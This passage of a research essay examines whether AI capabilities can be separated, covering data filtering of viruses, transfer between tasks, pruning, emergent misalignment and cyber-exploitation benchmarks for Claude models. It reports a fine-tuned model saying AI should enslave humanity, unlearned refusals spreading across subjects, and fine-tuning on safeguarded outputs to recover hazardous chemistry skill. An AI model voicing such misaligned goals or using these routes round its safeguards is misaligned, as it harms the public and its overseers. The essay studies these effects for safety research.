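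This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. It isn't conclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, changing the training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, since SGTM also gathers biology into a few reserved parameters, and a method might do less damage simply because its target is compact. The researchers also trained only one model at each level. They repeated the unlearning five times per setting but not the original training, so the error ranges don't include chance differences between models.

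The experiment also bears on the claim that dual-use entanglement is intrinsic to transformers. All six models had the same design and were trained on the same articles, yet biology was much more entangled with other subjects in some than in others. Neither the architecture nor the subject matter can explain that difference. The experiment doesn't rule out that some entanglement always remains. It also tested the separation of biology from everything else, while the claim is about harmful and benign uses of one concept. Biology did separate from the closer subjects of medicine and chemistry, but only about two-thirds as much as from general text.

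The training data can change entanglement as well, sometimes in a surprising direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. In a tiny network with twelve features and only four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of a rare feature brought its entanglement down towards the average. A filter that removes most but not all of a subject may therefore leave the remainder harder to isolate.

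They then trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic without steering, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity in their activations more accurately. Steering them away from toxicity also worked better, up to a point, and reduced their general ability less. A developer who wants polite output may do better by teaching a model what abuse looks like and then suppressing abuse in its output.

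This seems to contradict the case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between propensity and knowledge. Being rude takes no precise information, so a model can learn it from almost any text, and a clear internal representation of rudeness helps the developer suppress it. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them is unlikely to produce it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far. It is unclear where skills belong, because a skill can require precision, as a fact does, and yet be learned from many kinds of text.

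### Capabilities that return

Evo 2, a DNA model, shows how filtering can fall short. It learned to predict the next letter in genetic sequences from about 9 trillion base pairs drawn from all domains of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), they reported that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as intended.

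In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well excluding viruses from a model's training data keeps it from making good predictions about them. They gave the model a little further training on some of the excluded viruses and measured its predictions for others. When the added data included close relatives of a virus, predictions for that virus quickly became as good as those for harmless DNA from the original training. For more distant relatives, one test showed a modest improvement and the other showed no significant improvement.

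Before any retraining, a simple readout from Evo 2's activations could predict certain properties of viruses about as well as a readout from a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in much more than filtering, and there is no unfiltered copy of Evo 2. Some of the readout's success may also come from its training examples, which were similar to the test examples.

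The recovered ability was weak. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report a correlation of only about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one of the main tasks, and call this far too low for reliable misuse. The result is a reason not to rely on the filter, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous.

Models probably relearn excluded viruses so easily because viruses resemble one another. Wei and colleagues note that species within one group tend to be structurally similar, so a model that has seen several can predict much about another. Campbell and colleagues met the same problem when they left sensitive molecules out of their training data. To check a filter before relying on it, a developer could therefore add back a small, harmless sample of related material and measure how much the model's predictions improve on the material still excluded.

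## If learning one task improves another, are they one capability?

Evo 2 improved on viruses that were still missing from its training data. This is an example of transfer, in which training on one task changes performance on another. A critic of the separability claim can cite transfer as evidence, because if training on a harmless task makes a model better at a harmful one, both tasks seem to use the same capability. Anthropic's remark that nobody explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview's security skills could be used to support the same conclusion.

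### A ratio for transfer

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model on task A and another copy, for the same number of tokens, on task B. She tests both copies on B and calculates

T(A→B) = gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from the same amount of training on B

A ratio of 0 means that training on A did nothing for B, and a ratio of 1 means that it helped as much as training on B itself. Testing both copies on A gives T(B→A) in the same way. Here are some invented gains, in percentage points:

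| | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| Training on A | 25 | 9 |
| Training on B | 5 | 10 |

T(A→B) is 9/10, or 0.9, and T(B→A) is 5/25, or 0.2. If A and B were the same capability, training on B should have improved A much more than it did. Someone who trained only on A would not see this and might conclude that they are the same.

Gains like these can arise when B is a prerequisite of A. Let B be addition and A be long multiplication, which requires both adding and knowing the times tables. Suppose that before training, the model gets 80 per cent of additions and 50 per cent of times-table questions right. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of long multiplications right. Training on addition raises addition accuracy to 90 per cent, so long multiplication rises to 45 per cent, a gain of 5 points. Training on long multiplication gives the model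 practice at both skills. If addition rises to 89 per cent and times tables to 73 per cent, long multiplication rises to 65 per cent. That is a gain of 25 points in long multiplication and 9 points in addition.

The ratios alone don't show which task is the prerequisite. Suppose instead that A is reading charts and B is answering arithmetic questions about them. Training on A would improve B if the model's errors on the questions came mainly from misreading the charts. Training on B might only teach the model to guess answers from the wording of the questions, without improving its reading. The ratios could again be 0.9 and 0.2, but now A is the prerequisite. The researcher can check this with the earlier test for prerequisites, by giving the model correct chart readings.

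Unequal training data can also make transfer asymmetric. If A and B are one capability but the examples of A are twice as instructive as those of B, T(A→B) will be 2 and T(B→A) will be 0.5. Their product is still 1 if scores rise in proportion to what the model learns. In the table the product is 0.18, so better examples of A can't explain the asymmetry. Even a product of 1 wouldn't prove that A and B are one capability, because the training might have improved only a part that they share.

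### The training method matters too

Published measures of transfer often don't include a comparison with direct training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. This index shows whether training on mathematics helped with the other tasks, but not how much training on those tasks directly would have helped. A single benchmark can also change the index greatly. One model scored 741 per cent on other reasoning tasks, mostly because its score on one planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Without that benchmark, the index is about −25 per cent.

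In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions from a larger model, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. Average scores on mathematics rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with fine-tuning and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with fine-tuning but rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning. Transfer from mathematics to these tasks was negative with one method and positive with the other, so it can't be a fixed property of the capabilities.

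### What else can look like transfer

Some of that fall may have little to do with ability. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, where the answer is usually yes or no. Guessing would score far higher, so the model was probably answering in a form that the grading program didn't accept.

Learning the expected answer format can create apparent gains in the same way. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of the improvement on subjects outside the training data comes from format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that some apparent gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly raised the model to the level it had already reached without the prompt template. To control for format, a researcher can grade answers on content alone and train another copy of the model on the same format with unrelated content.

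Training can also make a model more willing to answer. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary instruction dataset, without any technique for getting past refusals, and its harmfulness score rose substantially, to 0.30. The model had probably become less inclined to refuse rather than better at harmful tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss. The released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. Further training raised its biology scores, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because its capabilities improved. To separate these effects, researchers should measure gains from a baseline that already answers, and Wallace and colleagues made such a version of gpt-oss for comparison.

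General practice is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding answers at random also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test. The gain was 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. In the transfer formula, these gains give a ratio of 0.74, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

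*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour that the model already has, and that some random updates then reinforce it. A researcher can correct for this by training a third copy on an unrelated task, C, and subtracting its gain on B from the other two copies' gains on B. In the invented example, if training on C raised B by 7 points, the corrected ratio would be (9 − 7)/(10 − 7), or 0.67 instead of 0.9. Training on task A with random rewards would be another useful control.

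The test questions may also overlap with the training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each problem on that mathematics test, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a newer test. Training may therefore have helped Qwen recall problems it had seen, though researchers still disagree about how much this explains. Researchers can control for this by searching the training data for overlaps and using test questions written after the model's data was collected.

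### From harmless training to hazardous tasks

Few studies directly measure transfer between a benign and a hazardous subject, and fewer measure it in both directions. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training a weaker model closed the gap to a stronger one on hazardous chemistry tasks. Training on benign chemistry closed 33.7 per cent of the gap and training on hazardous chemistry closed 50.9 per cent, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.66 if the amounts of training were equal.

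The baseline model did not refuse, so greater willingness to answer is unlikely to explain the result. Training on benign material from more distant sciences helped much less, even though the answers were similar in style and length, so imitation of the format is unlikely to explain most of the result. The two kinds of chemistry evidently share something that a model can learn from harmless examples. But Kaunismaa and colleagues didn't report how much hazardous training improves benign chemistry, so we can't tell whether transfer is equally strong in both directions. Their results also come from only eight hazardous tasks, graded by another model.

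A developer who withholds hazardous answers can't assume that the benign ones teach nothing hazardous. Transfer describes what happens during learning, so it doesn't show whether she could remove the hazardous capability from a finished model.

### Skills that build on one another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied a case in which training on simpler tasks determined whether a network learned a harder one at all. Their networks receive a string of ones and zeros, in which four "control bits" indicate which problem to solve and 64 "task bits" hold the data. In each of four simple problems, the network must give the parity of a separate set of four task bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. When all four control bits are on, the network must solve a composite problem, which is to give the parity of all 16 of those task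 bits together.

The researchers trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple problems and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite problem within 2 billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite problem alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing. The remaining bit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. After learning the four-bit problems, a network could compute the parity of each group of four in its first hidden layer and combine the four results in its second.

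Michaud and colleagues suggested this explanation and found some support for it. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite problem much more slowly than two-layer networks, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening the single layer to match the two-layer networks' parameter count didn't help. But even the one-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so broad training must also help in some other way.

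Practice at one parity problem doesn't always help with another, even though both can be described as "find the parity of these bits". In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied parity problems with separate control bits and no composites. In their mathematical model, progress on each skill depends only on examples of that skill, so the transfer ratio between any two is zero. Once calibrated on one skill, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would learn the others.

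### Why the skills were hard to prune

Michaud and colleagues then asked whether they could cut a broadly trained network down to one skill. They trained networks on two separate families of problems, each with three simple problems and their composite. They removed the neurons that mattered least for solving the first composite problem, retrained the network briefly, and checked whether it had lost the ability to solve the second.

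Pruning a network to keep its skill at one composite problem often did not remove its skill at the other. Even after the heaviest pruning that the first skill could survive, a little further training could restore some of the second. Some neurons mattered to most of the problems, including problems from different families. The entanglement varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some of them the same pruning did remove the second skill. The two composite problems use different task bits, so the entanglement came from how each network had learned them rather than from the problems themselves.

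A better method separated the skills. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the first composite problem while adding this penalty to its loss:

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights in a group)

Each group holds the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias, an adjustable constant. The penalty pushes whole groups toward zero during training, which concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. Afterwards, the researchers could prune more heavily without losing that skill, and they couldn't recover the other skill at any level of pruning. This shows that the two skills could be separated even though they had been entangled.

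The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important to Python. The method evidently found no compact set of "Python neurons" in the model. The researchers did not test the pruned model outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pruning removed other skills.

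### Needed to learn, or needed to use

A network may need one skill to learn another but no longer need the first skill afterwards, just as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until it is finished. Michaud and colleagues' first experiment shows only that the simple problems helped networks learn the composite one. They didn't remove the simple skills from a trained network to see whether the composite skill survived.

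A network that solves the composite problem by calculating four smaller parities needs those calculations, but it may not need the ability to report each parity as an answer. A researcher might be able to remove that ability alone and leave the network able to solve the composite problem. If the network solved the composite problem another way, she might be able to remove the smaller calculations too.

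Filtering training data tests whether a model needs one skill to learn another, while damaging a trained model tests whether it still needs the first skill to perform the second. A developer could find that leaving out hazardous material prevents a model from learning a useful skill, yet still be able to remove the hazardous capability after training without losing the useful skill. So neither a failed attempt to train a narrow model nor a high transfer ratio, which also describes learning, proves that a broad model's capabilities are inseparable.

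Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real skills depend on one another so strongly. They point out that developers can teach a car to drive itself without first training it on a broad collection of text.

### Emergent misalignment as transfer

Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the training task, is an example of transfer. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, including one that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while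 the original model gave none.

Betley and colleagues' controls suggest that the programming skill itself did not cause the spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the model still practised writing flawed code, but for a legitimate purpose.

Many researchers now explain the effect by "personas", characters that a model learned to represent in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. Steering the original model towards one of these features, which they call a "toxic persona", made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér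 and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent from steering single features in four open models. It traces such features to web text about villains and domination.

Other evidence suggests that training draws on something already in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning uses a set of directions that already represents such characters.

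*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the explanation remains contested, and cites evidence that a common measure of emergent misalignment doesn't distinguish it from a general loss of capability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, misalignment at first appeared to vanish after a few good examples, but this was largely an artefact of response length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 benign examples suppressed misalignment fully, and it is worth checking whether response length affected that result too.

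### When unlearning spreads

Fine-tuning on bad examples isn't the only way to spread unwanted behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, used unlearning to make two models stop refusing requests on one subject, either cybersecurity or a broader category they call "safety". They then measured refusals on seven subjects, including these two:

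| Model | Refusals unlearned | Cybersecurity refusals | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 10% | 37% |
| Qwen 7B | None | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen 7B | Cybersecurity | 10% | 91% |
| Qwen 7B | Safety | 13% | 18% |

If we count a fall in refusals as the gain, the transfer ratio from safety to cybersecurity is 0.93 in Mistral and 0.96 in Qwen. From cybersecurity to safety, it is 0.52 in Mistral and 0.09 in Qwen. The comparison is rough, especially for Qwen, because the researchers adjusted all of its weights to unlearn safety refusals but trained only small adapters for cybersecurity. Unlearning safety refusals also cut Mistral's refusals on a test of bias from 97 to 40 per cent. Training on examples of refusals from the affected subjects restored many of the lost refusals, but not all.

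Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused, not whether their answers were malicious. General knowledge scores hardly changed, though the researchers had picked versions of the models partly for that reason. The models became more willing to answer, but there is no evidence in the results that they became better at cybersecurity.

Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence about shared capabilities. When a model suggests robbing a bank to someone who needs money, it is using knowledge it already had, and training has only made it more likely to give that answer. Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning can reduce the spread of misbehaviour while leaving a model able to learn the narrow behaviour. To show that capability had transferred, a researcher would need to find a task that the model failed before training on insecure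 code, even when it tried, and succeeded at afterwards.

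## Is finding a software flaw the same capability as exploiting it?

Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview gained its security skills suggests that a single capability underlies all security work. The gap between Claude Opus 5's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them seems to suggest that there is more than one. To tell which is right, we first need to divide security work into steps.

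### Three jobs on one flaw

Suppose an online shop accepts an order for minus three shirts and calculates a negative bill. To find this flaw, someone has to notice that a quantity could be negative and that no other part of the program rejects it. To patch it, a programmer has to block such orders without breaking the returns page, which may use negative quantities. To exploit it, an attacker has to turn the negative bill into money, which fails if the payment service refuses it.

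Someone finding a software flaw, someone patching it and someone exploiting it all need to understand the same code and why it goes wrong. The finder can use an input that triggers the flaw to prove that the flaw is real, and the patcher can use it to check the repair. An attacker can start from the same input, so ordinary defensive work includes the first stage of an attack.

Each job also needs skills of its own. A finder has to decide where to look in a large program and which suspected flaws to dismiss. A patcher has to know what the program is supposed to do, so that the repair doesn't break anything else. An attacker usually has to complete the longest series of dependent steps, because modern software has protections against exploitation and because she needs a specific result, while a finder only needs to cause a failure.

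An attacker needs a flaw to exploit, but she can get one from somebody else. Testers therefore measure exploitation separately from finding flaws by giving a model a known flaw.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. It then compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on several tests, with the software that blocks harmful requests switched off.

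Only one of these tests, OSS-Fuzz, requires the model to find a flaw. The model starts from one of about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about what is wrong. It scores 0.2 for producing a crash that reveals a flaw, 1.0 for taking full control of what the program does next, and an intermediate score for partial control.

The other tests supply the flaw or measure something broader. In the Firefox test, the model gets 50 groups of known crashes from an old version of the browser and makes 250 attempts to build a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and awards up to 16 points for progress towards full control. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation in a simulated network.

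The table also includes Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber training from that model too. The last column shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the newer Opus model covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
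| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average points | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic's documents give two different values for the first Opus 4.8 figure. According to the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5 per cent of the OSS-Fuzz targets. According to the Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 cards, it failed on 38.5 per cent and so scored on 61.5 per cent. The higher figure is more plausible, because Anthropic describes Sonnet 5, which scored on 54.5 per cent, as slightly less capable on this test than Opus 4.8. If the lower figure were correct, the share of the gap closed would be 99 per cent.

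Opus 5 almost caught up at finding flaws, but it closed less of the gap on full exploits than on partial progress. Still, without deliberate cyber training, it built 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, complicate this picture. The institute ran early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to attack from a foothold inside. On the first, an office network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10. Neither model finished the second, which adds basic defences. Opus 5's best attempt there got one step further than Mythos 5's, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average. Neither finished the third, an industrial control system, though Opus 5 completed more steps on average. The institute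 judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small networks with weak security.

These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model may get far by combining common weaknesses, without doing the kind of work a new browser exploit requires. "Exploitation" may therefore cover at least two skills, with Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 in only one. But Opus 5 was also well behind on CyScenarioBench, which tests long operations too. With ten attempts each, the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be luck.

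### Does the missing training explain the gap?

If withholding offensive training caused the gap, as Anthropic suggested in SecurityWeek's account, the company held back exploitation while the ability to find flaws improved. Mythos Preview's results weaken this explanation. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained that model's security skills either, yet reports that the model built 12 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz and succeeded in 70.8 per cent of the Firefox attempts, both well above Opus 5's results. So a model can be much better than Opus 5 at exploitation without explicit cyber training, and whatever made Mythos Preview better may also explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

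One possible explanation is general ability, because a small difference in reliability grows over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. They look nearly equal on a one-step task, but on a 20-step task the first succeeds 36 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent. That ratio of three to one is close to the 13 full exploits against 4 on OSS-Fuzz, so a gap of that size could arise without any special skill at exploitation.

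*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 real flaws that a model has to turn into working exploits, gives some support to this idea. Anthropic used a version with 869 flaws. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Opus 5 as starting strongly when it had two hours but falling behind Mythos 5 when both had six. Mythos 5 may simply make better use of a long attempt. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, Opus 5's average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 when the surrounding software urged it to continue after it stopped early, so this much of its shortfall came from a propensity to give up.

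However, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of coding and professional work, some of which involve long tasks. If Opus 5 were generally worse at long tasks, we would expect it to do worse on those tests too. Its weakness may therefore be specific to exploitation, but the comparison doesn't show that withheld training caused it.

Four of Anthropic's models have almost the same score for finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz but very different numbers of full exploits. The similarity in flaw-finding scores is less certain than it looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) provides the figures for the newest model, Mythos 5.1.

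| Model | Found a flaw | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The models may be equally good at finding flaws, or about four-fifths of the entry points may be easy for all of them and the rest nearly impossible under the conditions of the test. In the second case, the scores would cluster around 80 per cent even if one model were much better at finding difficult flaws. The test also doesn't show how the models would do on undiscovered flaws, because all the entry points have known inputs that crash the program. CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, has a similar problem. Anthropic dropped it from the tests for Opus 5 because the best models' scores were close to the maximum.

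Anthropic cites the Firefox results as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. But the model is given the crashes at the start of the Firefox test, so partial success measures an early stage of exploitation. OSS-Fuzz is therefore the only test in the comparison that supports the claim that the two models find flaws about equally well.

The exploitation figures also have weaknesses. If two models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still happen about one time in twenty. The Firefox figures are larger, but a few flaws can account for most of the successes. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4 per cent when the two easiest flaws were removed. The 250 attempts are therefore a much narrower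 sample of exploitation than one would expect from their number.

Even with perfect measurements, the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would be a single dissociation, which can occur just because one task is harder than the other. Stronger evidence would be a crossover, where one model is better at finding flaws and the other is better at exploiting them. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview come close to this pattern, since Opus 5 found flaws at 2.7 percentage points more of the entry points but built 8 fewer full exploits. However, if we treat the results as independent, two models equally good at finding flaws would differ by at least 2.7 points by chance nearly one time in five.

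### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic said it had tried to make Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, worse at cyber tasks, which is different from simply not training it on them. Bathgate reports in *'We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities'* that Anthropic also called the model a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, so the attempt evidently left its coding ability intact.

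Opus 4.7 also retained its cyber ability. *Firefox 147* records that Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 15.2 per cent of attempts in the Firefox test, and Anthropic later reported 35.2 per cent for Opus 4.7. On CyberGym, the share of flaws reproduced rose from 67 to 73.1 per cent. Opus 4.7 might have improved even more without the effort, but Anthropic has not published the comparison needed to find out, which would be with a copy that had the same training apart from that effort.

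Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in the Firefox test and on ExploitBench, but not on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic reports that full exploits in the Firefox test rose from 1.2 to 8.8 per cent, and the average ExploitBench score from 3.66 to 5.45. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of Firefox but seldom went on to a full exploit. On OSS-Fuzz the two models were roughly equal, though Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 on three targets and Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6.

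Anthropic's blocking software lowered Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym from 78.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The model's weights were the same, so the drop doesn't reflect a lost capability.

Sonnet 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also did not deliberately train on cyber tasks, is the only one in this sequence with a clear drop in a score. Anthropic reports that it reproduced 52.7 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, down from 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. But it found flaws at 54.5 per cent of the OSS-Fuzz entry points, up from 31.6 per cent, and made slightly more progress on exploitation, though neither model completed an exploit in the Firefox test or ExploitBench.

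This suggests that a model's ability to reproduce a flaw from a description can change separately from its ability to find one without help. The evidence is weak because at least one of the models in the OSS-Fuzz comparison ran with older surrounding software, which could have changed its score. A developer concerned about misuse would also not choose this decline, because Sonnet 5 had become worse at reproducing reported flaws, which defenders need to do before they can fix them, but no worse at exploiting flaws.

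Later models don't show coding improving faster than exploitation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts and 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places it level with Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on most other work. An Opus model had therefore caught up in general ability and exploitation at the same time. Anthropic doesn't mention in its summary of the cyber results whether it had withheld cyber training again. If it had, the gap in July would have been only a delay; otherwise, the training might have closed the gap.

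Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Sonnet 5.5, also released in September, beat Anthropic's flagship model on one coding test. It was the first Sonnet model to have the strict cyber limits that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. A developer needs such limits less if a model can get better at coding without getting better at exploitation, so Anthropic probably did not expect one to improve without the other.

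Coding scores are nevertheless a poor guide to how much models differ at exploitation. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming work, Resilient Cyber reports scores of 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 80.3 per cent for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added protections. The corresponding rates of full Firefox exploits are 8.8 and 88.4 per cent. The same improvement in general ability could produce both differences if exploitation depends on completing a long chain of steps.

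### The same flaws, tested three ways

All the comparisons so far either test finding and exploitation on different collections of software or leave out patching. *BountyBench* (2025) tests detection, exploitation and patching in one framework. It uses 25 systems with complex, real code and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties. It also varies how much information an agent receives, so a tester can make a flaw easier to find.

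In *BountyBench*, the agents did well at exploiting and patching flaws but struggled to detect new ones. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern on OSS-Fuzz, where it found a flaw at most entry points but rarely reached a full exploit. The difference in tasks is a likelier reason than the agents' age. The *BountyBench* agents were much older, but that alone would not reverse the order. A model that starts at a known entry point has much less to search than one that must examine a whole system, and a browser has stronger protections against exploitation than many other programs.

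Exploitation isn't always harder than detection, and "finding flaws" is too broad a name for one capability. An agent that does badly at detection in *BountyBench* may do well on OSS-Fuzz, where the search is narrower. Agents do better at exploitation in one benchmark and at detection in the other, but this doesn't prove that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. A single ability could produce both results if the more demanding task differs between the benchmarks.

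Benchmark scores may make patching look easier than it is. *PatchBench* (2026) re-examines SEC-bench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent repairs real flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 per cent of them with at most $5 to spend on each. But the flaws are public, so the model may have reproduced the official repairs from its training data. The test also mainly checks whether one known input still causes a crash, so a patch could pass while leaving the underlying flaw in place or breaking something that used to work.

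In the shop example, a patch that rejected only orders for exactly minus three shirts would pass such a test. Writing that patch takes almost none of the understanding needed to find or exploit the flaw. If a developer damaged a model's ability to exploit flaws and its patching score stayed at 97 per cent, she would not know whether the model could still patch carefully. She would need tests with new flaws, several ways of triggering each one, and checks that the program still works normally.

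### Which pairs are identical, entangled or separable?

Finding a software flaw to fix it and finding it to attack it are the same capability if both people have the same access to the program. The input and the right answer are the same, just as the drug designer and the poisoner could both use one list of toxic molecules. But a defender usually has the program's source code, while an outsider may have only the compiled version that computers run. Finding flaws in compiled code takes some different skills, so a model's developer could in principle limit that capability separately.

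Finding and patching flaws are probably entangled, since both depend on understanding why code fails. They are unlikely to be identical, because finding requires search and patching requires preserving what works. *BountyBench* is consistent with this, as agents could often repair a flaw they had been shown but had trouble detecting new ones. There is less reason to separate this pair, since both skills are useful to defenders. No published experiment measures the side effects of separating them.

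Patching and exploiting also share the work of diagnosing a flaw, but their later steps differ more, since an attacker has to defeat the program's protections while a patcher has to keep all its functions working. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that they are separate capabilities. The evidence is thin, though, because good scores on both in one benchmark could come from one shared ability or from two.

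Coding and exploitation seem strongly linked. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet the model produced more full exploits as its coding improved. Training on ordinary programming probably teaches many of the skills needed for exploitation, although the system cards don't isolate that effect from other changes between models.

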